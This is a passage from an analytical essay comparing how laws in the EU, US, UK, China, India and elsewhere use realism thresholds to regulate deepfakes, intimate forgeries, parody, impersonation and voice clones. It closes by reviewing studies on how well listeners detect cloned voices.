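The Commission justifies its broad reading by pointing to the rule's purpose, which is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. It argues that content showing things that could plausibly exist can be a major source of deception. This is a good argument, because an advert in which an invented doctor recommends a useless medicine can mislead patients just as badly as one with a real doctor's face. A strict reading of "existing" might leave the invented doctor's advert unlabelled. The broadcasters' reading of the word is more natural, but the Commission's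 is better suited to preventing deception.

The Commission also met some of the objections in the final guidelines. It added the passages on deployment context and audience expectations, and the car example suggests that a real sofa in a generated living room needs no label. Reed Smith nevertheless concludes that the definition was not narrowed. That is right about the core of the definition, which still covers invented people and applies regardless of intent or consent.

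### Intimate images that are "indistinguishable" from real ones

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets a higher bar for realism. It criminalises publishing online a "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made or altered intimate image of an identifiable person. The offence applies only if a reasonable person, looking at the image "as a whole", would find it "indistinguishable" from a real one.

For images of adults, prosecutors also have to show that:

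- the person didn't consent to publication
- the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting
- the image isn't a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors it is three years, and the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

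This offence doesn't cover a crude sexual cartoon of a colleague, however cruel. A lifelike nude with a badly drawn hand is harder to classify. A literal reading of "indistinguishable" would let the publisher escape liability because of the hand, even though the victim would be about as humiliated. The words "as a whole" may prevent this, since a court could find that the overall image looked like a real photograph. The Act also doesn't specify a viewing time or distance, although Kamali and colleagues showed that people catch more fakes when they look for longer.

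The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue, uses the same test of realism, but the U.S. Senate text covers a forgery regardless of any label, accompanying information or context. This would prevent a publisher from arguing that a large "made with AI" caption makes the image distinguishable from a real one. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). Covering labeled forgeries makes sense because an image that looks real can harm the victim even if nobody believes it is real.

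The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement refers to an "intimate visual depiction" and doesn't repeat the "indistinguishable" test from the Act's criminal provisions. A platform may therefore have to remove an obvious fake that would not support a criminal charge, though the Act doesn't expressly settle this.

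The first conviction under the Take It Down Act did little to clarify the test, because the defendant pleaded guilty and no jury had to decide whether his forgeries were indistinguishable from real images. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced that James Strahler had admitted publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports a sentence of 15 years, most of it presumably for the cyberstalking and the child sexual abuse depictions.

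The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images uses the word "realistic" instead. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A company may not supply a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards.

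Under the introductory notes to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body appears "in a credible real-life manner", even if the surroundings are absurd or the body doesn't match the person's own. A photorealistic nude of a colleague on the moon would qualify, but a cartoonish or physically impossible body would not. The lawmakers present the limit to realistic depictions as a way to protect freedom of expression.

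"Credible" seems easier to satisfy than "indistinguishable", so the ban would probably cover the nude with the bad hand. But it leaves out realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok images that caused outrage showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those would fall outside the ban however photorealistic they were.

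### Images of child abuse in American and British law

American law on child abuse imagery also uses "indistinguishable", because the Supreme Court rejected an earlier, broader ban. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 banned sexual images that appeared to show a minor, even if no child had been involved. The Court struck that part down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Earlier cases had allowed bans on child pornography largely because producing it required the abuse of a child, and the Court found that wholly virtual images had no such victim. It also thought the ban was so broad that it threatened serious films about teenage sexuality.

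The government had argued that realistic virtual images would make it hard to prove that other images showed real children. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. This is a direct objection to any realism threshold that would ban an image merely because it is hard to tell from an illegal one.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. It covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the child was real. The definition expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Defendants can generally avoid conviction under this part of the law by proving that no actual minor was used. That defence isn't available for the separate category of images altered to show an identifiable child.

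Sexual drawings of children can still be illegal under a federal obscenity statute, even if the child doesn't exist. An obscene cartoon can bring the same penalties as an obscene photorealistic image, so realism affects which law applies more than the severity of the punishment. Unrealistic material that isn't obscene is the main category left uncovered. Whether the government can punish private possession is also contested. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing AI-generated images at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects private possession of obscenity. The government appealed.

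British law uses realism to grade offences. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, whether or not the child exists. Making or distributing either kind carries up to ten years in prison. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 created a separate offence of possessing other "prohibited images" of children, such as drawings and cartoons, with a maximum sentence of three years.

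The non-photographic offence is also narrower. An image must be pornographic, obscene in character and focused on specified sexual content, whereas a pseudo-photograph only has to be indecent. Neither law therefore covers a drawing that is merely indecent. British law is the clearest example of a safeguard that tightens with realism, but it also bans the worst images that don't look like photographs.

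In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the court read "appears to be a photograph" literally. It held that an exhibit made from parts of two photographs taped together wasn't a pseudo-photograph because it obviously consisted of two pieces, although it said a photocopy of the exhibit might be. Parliament later extended the 1978 Act to tracings and other images derived from photographs, so someone who runs an indecent photograph through a cartoon filter can't avoid the Act simply by making the image less realistic.

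### Labelling rules in China and India, and a Danish right to one's likeness

China's rules depend more on the kind of service that made a picture than on how the picture looks. Its 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" require a conspicuous label on several kinds of AI output, including imitated voices, generated or swapped faces and immersive realistic scenes, when they may confuse or mislead the public. Labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 also require marks in the file's metadata, and an accompanying national standard sets dimensions for visible labels. On an image, the height of the text must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. Officials can check this without judging how real the picture looks.

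India's rules, amended in February 2026, come closer to a realism threshold. They apply to audio and visual material that appears real and shows a person or event in a way likely to be perceived as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". Platforms must ensure such material is labelled. The definition doesn't mention objects or places, so a fake photograph of an empty kitchen seems to fall outside it, although the same picture could count as a deep fake under EU law.

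In July 2025 Denmark's culture ministry proposed a different approach, based on copyright law. Its draft bill would give everyone a right to stop others from sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent, and the right would last until 50 years after their death. Because an imitation must be both realistic and of a real person, the bill would not cover a photorealistic picture of nobody in particular, or a cartoon of someone everyone recognised.

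### Banknotes and imitation guns

None of these AI laws sets a numerical limit on realism, but rules on pictures of money do. The European Central Bank's 2013 decision on reproducing euro notes prohibits copies that the public might mistake for genuine notes, and lists copies that are allowed. The US Treasury has similar rules for colour illustrations of dollars.

| Type of copy | Small enough | Large enough |
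|---|---|---|
| Euro note, one side | At most 75% of the original length and width | At least 125% |
| Euro note, both sides | At most 50% | At least 200% |
| US note in colour, one side only | Less than 75% | More than 150% |

A €20 note measures 133 by 72 millimetres. An advertiser can print one side of it at 167 by 90 millimetres or larger, however realistic it looks, because a copy that size would be too big to use as money in a shop.

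Size means little on a screen, so the European Central Bank has separate conditions for digital copies. Each copy must have "SPECIMEN" diagonally across it, and its resolution can't exceed 72 dots per inch at the note's original size. That limits a €20 note to a width of about 377 pixels. The US rules instead require people to destroy or delete the files and plates after their final use.

Rules on imitation firearms use colour in a similar way. US federal rules require most toy and imitation guns to have a blaze-orange plug in the barrel or an orange band at least 6 millimetres deep around the muzzle, unless the whole gun is transparent or brightly coloured. Traditional BB, paintball and pellet guns are exempt.

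In Britain, the Violent Crime Reduction Act 2006 restricts the manufacture, import and sale of imitation firearms that are "indistinguishable, for all practical purposes, from a real firearm". An imitation still counts if only an expert, or someone examining it closely, could tell the difference. This test specifies who is looking and how carefully, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. Regulations from 2007 give manufacturers simple ways to avoid the restrictions. An imitation is unrealistic if it is less than 38 millimetres high and 70 millimetres long, or if its main colour is one of seven bright ones, such as red, pink or blue.

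Fixed lines work in these cases for several reasons. A banknote has one correct size and design, so an inspector can check a copy with a ruler. The danger is also specific: someone might accept the note as payment or think the gun can fire. A newspaper can still illustrate an article with an enlarged note, and a pink water pistol still works, so the rules barely hinder honest users. And the rules on guns apply mainly to manufacturers, importers and sellers, who are much easier to inspect than everyone who might own one.

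Even so, people can remove the markings. In 2014 a police officer in Cleveland shot dead Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who had been playing with an airsoft gun that no longer had its orange tip. A criminal can also paint a real gun orange. People can likewise crop out AI labels and strip metadata from a file.

The size and resolution limits for pictures of banknotes transfer badly to AI images. A fake picture of a senator has no standard original to measure it against, and changing its size doesn't make it less believable. Lowering the resolution may not help either. A 377-pixel picture of a €20 note is nearly useless to a counterfeiter, but a 377-pixel video of a senator taking a bribe could pass for security footage, a style that OpenAI's red teamers found made unconvincing fakes more believable.

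## How does the law separate parody from impersonation?

American courts generally protect a parody, even one that closely resembles the original, if a reasonable audience would understand that it isn't stating facts. Impersonation is usually unlawful because the impersonator uses a false identity to get money or to make people act on it. The realism of the imitation can affect whether a court finds parody or unlawful impersonation, but it seldom decides the matter. California and Hawaii gave realism a bigger role in their laws on election deepfakes, and federal judges struck those laws down.

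### What a reasonable reader would believe

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advert for Campari, an Italian liqueur. Real Campari adverts had celebrities talk suggestively about their "first time" drinking it. The fake one had the television preacher Jerry Falwell describe a drunken first time with his mother in an outhouse. It carried a small-print notice not to take it seriously. Falwell sued for libel and emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advert as describing actual facts, but it awarded Falwell damages for distress.

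In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court overturned an award to Jerry Falwell for emotional distress over a parody of him in the magazine. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for distress over such a publication without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

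The advert imitated a Campari advert fairly well, but readers could tell it was a joke because the story was absurd. Its implausibility therefore mattered more than its realistic layout.

*Novak v. City of Parma* was a harder case because the imitation was closer. In 2016 Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, made a Facebook page with the same name and profile picture as the local police department's. One post advertised a police job fair and strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. Another offered teenagers free abortions in a police van. The page was up for roughly 12 hours, and about a dozen people called the police about it. Officers arrested Novak, and he spent four days in jail. A jury later acquitted him of disrupting police operations.

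Novak then sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court let much of the case continue, writing that the legal standard is a reasonable reader, not the "most gullible person on Facebook". The European Commission takes nearly the opposite approach in its labelling guidelines, which also protect easily misled viewers.

But Novak lost in 2022. When the real department posted a warning about the fake page, Novak copied the warning onto the fake page and deleted comments that exposed it. The court ruled that the officers could reasonably have believed that these acts weren't protected speech, so Novak couldn't sue them. Novak had acted to keep people fooled, though the page looked no more realistic than before. A sympathetic reader could argue that copying the warning was itself part of the parody.

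The satirical newspaper *The Onion* filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to hear Novak's appeal. It argued that a parody has to imitate its target closely, because the humour comes from readers taking it seriously for a moment and then realising their mistake, and that a label at the top would spoil this effect. *The Onion* illustrated the point by claiming, in the sober style of a court filing, that it had 4.3 trillion daily readers. The Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

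This is a serious problem for realism thresholds, because a rule that tightens as an imitation improves will restrict skilful parody more than clumsy parody. But *The Onion*'s argument is weaker when nothing gives the joke away. A claim of 4.3 trillion readers is absurd enough for people to see the joke, but viewers of a lifelike video of a senator taking an envelope of cash may never realise their mistake.

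### What buyers would believe about a product

Trademark law deals with a different kind of confusion. VIP Products sells Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy that looks like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. Its label replaces "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". Buyers might think that Jack Daniel's had made or approved the toy, even though nobody would mistake it for whiskey.

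In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), the Supreme Court held that VIP's parody got no special protection because VIP was using the imitation as its own brand. The lower courts had to decide whether buyers were likely to be confused about the source, and the parody still mattered to that question because companies rarely make fun of themselves. Justice Sonia Sotomayor separately warned that people surveyed may say a company approved a parody only because they wrongly assume that all parodies need permission.

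In 2025 the trial judge found that VIP's toy was unlikely to confuse buyers but had unlawfully damaged the whiskey's reputation by associating it with dog excrement. VIP lost on the reputation claim even though customers understood the joke, which shows that a commercial parody can cause harm without deceiving people.

In politics, one kind of confusion can also occur without the other. Viewers of a mock advert might understand that the senator never took the envelope but wrongly believe that a rival's campaign paid for the advert. The *Falwell* test concerns whether viewers believe the accusation, so it wouldn't cover their mistake about the advert's source.

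### The Kamala Harris video and California's AB 2839

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a video called "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video that day in a post that got more than 100 million views, according to the *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal. On 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

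One of them, AB 2839, covered election material that someone had digitally created or altered so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". This was a realism threshold, but the law also required the distributor to act knowingly and with malice. The material also had to be harmful in a particular way, such as by showing a candidate doing something they hadn't done that was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or chances of election. The restrictions began 120 days before an election and, for some material, lasted until 60 days after it.

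Satirists could avoid liability by adding a statement that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the statement had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other. On Kohls's video it would have filled the whole frame. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, alleges that legislators had replaced an outright exception for satire with the labelling rule.

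Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025). California had argued that the law did not cover parody, because a reasonable person wouldn't mistake a parody for an authentic record. This argument is close to the *Falwell* test and seems mostly right for the Harris video, since few people would believe that a candidate had paid for an advert calling herself a diversity hire.

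Mendez rejected the argument partly because California had said earlier in the case that a voter could have concluded that the video was real. He also read the law as covering anything that appeared authentic "in some respect", so an accurate copy of Harris's voice was enough. That reading is debatable, since a voice can be accurate while the words make clear that the video is a joke. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota took the opposite view of a similar law that Kohls had challenged, finding that it didn't cover his labelled parodies. In favour of Mendez's reading, California's law had a special rule for labelling satire, which would have been pointless if satire could never look authentic.

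### Why AB 2839 failed

The First Amendment protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. States can still punish some kinds of falsehood, such as fraud and defamation, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 went well beyond them. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and suffered an injury, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm was reasonably likely.

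Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted political speech according to its content. This standard requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. California met the first requirement by pointing to real examples of deception, including robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote.

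It failed the second for several reasons. The law covered only fakes that harmed a candidate or undermined confidence in an election, so a fake of a candidate taking a bribe could be illegal, while an equally convincing fake of the same candidate pulling a child from a river would be legal. The law also let anyone who received the material sue for damages, even if the person they sued had only reposted it. Mendez thought this could invite malicious lawsuits that would scare people out of lawful speech.

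Mendez also suggested narrower laws. California could, for instance, ban false statements about when and where to vote, or allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue. It could also rely on existing laws against defamation and invasion of privacy.

The law was also too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others, so it isn't obvious whether it would hurt the candidate. When Mendez asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, which had prompted the law, California's lawyer wouldn't take a position.

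Mendez objected that the label "would kill the joke". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had been more open to labels in 2024. Mendez wrote then that a narrow enough labelling rule might be constitutional, and he left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio. In 2025 the court struck down that requirement too, because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves. California offered to drop the rule on text size, but Mendez answered that the remaining rule would single out satire for labels and leave more harmful fakes without them.

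California's best argument was that corrections don't work well enough. Its expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for the government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, X's crowd-written corrections, already offered fact-checking at scale. The experiments described earlier give California some support, since neither warnings nor fact-checks fully undid a fake's effect. But they also suggest that AB 2839's label for satirists would have worked imperfectly.

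The court found only that realism and a guess about future harm weren't enough to justify this law, so a state may still be able to regulate some realistic political fakes. The order also protects only the named plaintiffs, and because it comes from a trial court, it doesn't bind other judges.

### The separate problem with AB 2655

California's second law, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to remove, within 72 hours, deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains. Unlike AB 2839, it had exceptions for satire and parody, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*.

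Judge Mendez struck down California's AB 2655 for a reason unrelated to parody or realism. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally stops states from holding platforms liable as the publishers of what their users post. Mendez decided that removing and labelling posts are publishing decisions, so California couldn't force platforms to make them. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes him as saying that no part of AB 2655 could be "salvaged". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars enforcement against X and the video platform Rumble, and leaves their First Amendment claims undecided.

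California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in case No. 25-6138. It argues that AB 2655 gives platforms no editorial choice about reported deepfakes and therefore doesn't treat them as publishers. The platforms reply that Section 230 forbids laws that force a publisher's decision, and that they would still have to judge which posts AB 2655 covered. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists the brief opposing California, filed on 11 March 2026, as the latest step. The appeal concerns AB 2655 and won't decide whether AB 2839 was constitutional.

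The platforms' practical concern is reasonable. In August 2024 an account supporting Harris posted a five-second clip of the vice-presidential candidate JD Vance saying that the "anti-union" label sometimes fits Republicans. The clip stopped just before Vance said that it didn't fit him or Trump. Every frame and word was real, but the edit changed the meaning, so it is unclear whether the clip was an "authentic record".

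### Hawaii's Act 191 and Montana's SB 25

Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February of each election year until the general election. It covered digitally made election messages that would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe someone had said or done something they hadn't. The act made it a crime to distribute such a message in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. As in California, a label could prevent liability, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest text. If the maker had altered existing material, the label also had to cite the original.

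The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, challenged the law. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Donald Trump endorsing the state's governor, Josh Green, and of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The state answered that satire by definition fell outside the law's scope, because no reasonable viewer would believe it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It noted that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, that fact-checkers had examined them, and that O'Brien's AI images looked remarkably like Green. The last point is weak, because an image can look exactly like Green and still be an obvious joke. But the plaintiffs only had to show that the law arguably covered their posts, a low standard, and the fake endorsement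 could easily have fooled people who didn't know O'Brien's views.

Hawaii's Act 191 avoided some of California's mistakes. It covered fakes that helped candidates as well as fakes that hurt them, and it didn't let every recipient sue. The court still found that it would probably work one-sidedly, since no candidate would sue over a fake that won them votes. The court also objected that the law punished a mere risk of harm. Hawaii's lawyers had conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person.

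The two sides' experts disagreed about fact-checking. Hawaii's expert argued that deepfakes are realistic and spread quickly. The plaintiffs' expert answered that written misinformation is also convincing and also spreads quickly, which fits the results of the Warren experiment. Both experts thought that teaching people about digital media would help. Hawaii's expert noted that such teaching would cost more than a ban, but the court ruled that a state can't restrict speech to save money.

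The court was probably too optimistic about education, since the gains from training described earlier were modest. But the state had the burden of showing that the alternatives wouldn't work, and its own expert had partly endorsed one of them. The court barred the state from enforcing Act 191 and, unlike Mendez, didn't limit the order to the plaintiffs.

A Montana case shows that these objections don't depend on humour. A political committee sent flyers with digitally altered photographs of candidates, with additions that included pride flags and preferred pronouns, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Three candidates complained under SB 25, the state's deepfake law. In September, a federal judge ruled that Montana couldn't stop the committee from using AI-generated adverts in that year's election, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks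 Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. The order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs. It rested on grounds like those in California and Hawaii, although a voter might well have taken an added pride flag as real.

### Impersonation and fraud

Laws against impersonation depend much less on how good a fake looks. Since April 2024, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has prohibited posing as a government body or a business in commerce. It also covers false claims of affiliation or endorsement. The falsehood has to be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do.

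A badly spelt email with a copied bank logo can break the FTC's impersonation rule, while a flawless AI video of the bank's chief executive probably doesn't if it's a comedy sketch and sells nothing. The rule as first adopted covers only the impersonation of governments and businesses, but in 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to individuals, partly because of AI.

A federal criminal law similarly makes it a crime to pretend to be a federal officer and either act as one or use the pretence to demand or obtain something of value. A guest who merely wears a perfect FBI jacket to a costume party doesn't break this law, but someone who wears a cheap copy and demands a shopkeeper's cash does.

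A person who sues for fraud generally has to prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement about something important
- the defendant knew it was false and intended the victim to rely on it
- the victim reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result.

Criminal wire fraud is broader in one respect, because prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property through material lies but needn't prove that anyone believed them. In both cases realism matters indirectly. A convincing fake makes it easier to show that the victim's reliance was reasonable, and the effort put into it may be evidence of intent. But using a crude fake to take someone's money is still fraud.

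These laws are easier to defend under the First Amendment than AB 2839 because they target what someone does with a false identity. In the 2024 order, Mendez noted that *Alvarez* had left room for laws against impersonating government officers. But the laws are less useful against political deepfakes, because someone who posts a fake video of a senator to change votes may not want money and may never claim to be the senator.

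### Digital replicas

Some newer laws give people control over AI copies of themselves, often called digital replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) extended the state's protection of people's names and likenesses to their voices, including simulated ones. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would give everyone a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance.

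The bill covers only replicas that are "highly realistic" and, as in the Danish proposal, identifiable as a particular person. For those replicas, liability depends mainly on consent. Nobody has to be deceived, and a notice saying that AI made the replica is no defence. By contrast, New York's first law on digital replicas, passed in 2020, let producers who used replicas of dead performers avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer. A disclaimer makes sense as a defence if the law aims to stop audiences being misled, but not if it aims to settle who controls a person's voice.

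Both the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill make exceptions for satire and parody. The exceptions are necessary because a satirist can't expect consent from the target. But a court still has to decide whether a realistic fake is a parody before it knows whether its maker needed permission.

### Satire under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, when a deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work, the person responsible has to disclose only that AI generated or altered the content, in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. A small notice would probably be enough, whereas California and Hawaii could have required text that filled the screen.

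This answers part of the objection that a label ruins the joke. But the Act also requires disclosure by the time people first see the content, so a satirist can't save it for the end. And because the lighter rule covers only work that is "evidently" satirical, it applies to the obvious satire that least needs a label, while deadpan imitation of the kind *The Onion* defended may fall under the full rule. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, but it places the heavier burden on subtler satire.

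The EU Court of Justice has defined parody, though in copyright law. In 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a member of a far-right Flemish party, handed out calendars with a cover based on an old comic book. The original showed a character scattering coins to a crowd. Deckmyn's version replaced the character with the mayor of Ghent and the crowd with people who wore veils or had dark skin.

In *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014), the court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, be "noticeably different" from it, and express humour or mockery. It needn't be original in its own right, make fun of the work it copies or name its source. National courts must also balance the parodist's freedom of expression against the rights of the copyright owner, who may have a legitimate interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message.

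A parody can be "noticeably different" from the original without being less realistic, because the difference doesn't have to be in the quality of the drawing. Deckmyn could copy the comic's style closely because the people in the picture had changed. The case concerned copying a work rather than a person's face, so it offers only an analogy for deciding when a deep fake is satirical.

### One clip, posted twice

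Suppose a satirist who earns money from a comedy channel makes a photorealistic ten-second video of a senator taking an envelope of cash. In the video, the senator says in a cloned voice, "This will help me stay independent." The satirist posts it a month before an election under the title "Senator's new campaign ad (PARODY)". A private citizen who dislikes the senator then downloads the video and reposts it as "leaked footage", knowing that it's fake. Both posts contain the same video, so they are equally realistic.

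| Test | Satirist's post | Repost as "leaked footage" |
|---|---|---|
| *Falwell* and defamation | Protected, because the title and channel make the joke clear | Possible defamation, because it states a fact that the reposter knows is false |
| Trademark law | No claim unless the satirist uses the campaign's branding to sell something | The same |
| California's AB 2839, if it were enforceable | Covered on Mendez's reading unless it had the required label | Covered, if it was likely to harm the senator |
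| Hawaii's Act 191, before the ruling | Outside the law according to the state, but arguably covered according to the court | Probably covered if it counted as opposing the senator's election |
| FTC rule and fraud | No violation | No violation unless the reposter uses the clip to get money or poses as a business or official body in commerce |
| NO FAKES bill | Probably exempt as parody | Unclear, since the clip began as parody but the reposter isn't using it as one |
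| EU AI Act | A light label if the satire is evident, and a full one otherwise | No duty to label for a private person who only reposts it |
| *Deckmyn* | Humour is present, but the test applies only if the clip copies an existing work | The humour is much harder to see |

The defamation test separates the two posts most clearly, because it takes account of the caption and of what each person knew. But a defamation case can take years, and the election is a month away. The EU rule applies sooner but falls on the wrong person here, since the satirist has to add a label and the person spreading the lie doesn't. A label burned into the video may survive the repost, but if it appears only in the title, the reposter can remove it by writing a new title.

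## Does a realism threshold work for cloned voices?

A realism threshold works poorly for cloned voices, because realism can mean sounding human or sounding like a particular person. A scammer posing as a bank clerk needs only a human-sounding voice, since the victim has never heard the clerk speak. A scammer posing as the victim's sister needs one that also sounds like the sister. A threshold that tests for only one kind of realism can miss a dangerous voice.

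A voice clone is an AI voice made from recordings of a real person. A generic AI voice may be just as fluent, but it imitates nobody. Speech researchers often score how natural a clone sounds separately from how closely it resembles the person, as Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) did for three cloning systems in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*.

### Sounding human and sounding like someone

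Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran one experiment on each part. They cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator. In the likeness experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some clips were synthetic. The median participant answered "same person" for all pairs from one real speaker, 83% of pairs of a real speaker and their clone, and 11% of pairs of different real speakers with similar voices.

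In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. This gives a d′ of about 0.7 and an accuracy close to the 62% average for audio in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues. A listener may therefore suspect that a voice is artificial and still think it sounds exactly like the person it copies.

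The listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and people might do better with a voice they know. The limited evidence on this is not encouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it as a clone only 37% of the time.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 human voices with 40 clones of them and 40 generic AI voices. Three groups of 50 people judged from a single sentence whether each voice was human.

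| Voices in the test | Human voices called human | Clones called human | Generic AI voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

People could hardly tell the clones from the human voices. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, which may have made the real speakers sound less human. The same 40 human recordings scored from 62% to 81%, depending on the voices they were compared with. A developer could therefore change a model's realism score just by choosing different comparison voices.

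A threshold set at 50% in this test would restrict the clones and exempt the generic voices. But before learning that any of the voices were synthetic, the first group had rated the generic ones slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100). *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between how human a voice sounds and how well listeners respond to it. Listeners chose AI speech over an actor's as more human-like in 19% of trials, but as the voice they would rather talk to in 36%.

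Confusing the two parts of realism could also mislead a court. When a suspect denies having made a recording, a forensic examiner may calculate a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the recording fits the suspect than somebody else. A ratio above 1 points towards the suspect. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, had a practising Czech examiner analyse 20 recordings of four public figures. The genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four full ElevenLabs clones scored 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner flagged neither as synthetic, despite knowing that some recordings might be. The study shows that a good match with a suspect's voice is no evidence that a human was speaking, though one examiner and four clones are too few to show how often this would happen in practice.

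Listeners have become worse at telling real speech from fake since 2021. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 people and 138 speech systems. The share of fakes that people caught barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but the share of real recordings they accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people distrust real speech more and are no worse at hearing fakes. Greater distrust can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would have led people to catch more fakes. I calculate from these rates that d′, a measure of how well listeners distinguish real from fake regardless of how suspicious they are, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

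Conversation is harder to fake than a recorded sentence. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 people talked with nine AI systems in a studio, and 397 others judged the recordings. The judges took the AI systems for human in 7% to 31% of trials, and real English speakers for human in 87%. The systems understood the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular and they seldom said "um". The systems tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better. A scammer can also talk through software that changes one voice into another, so that the timing and hesitations come from a person.

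### Why a phone call needs less fidelity

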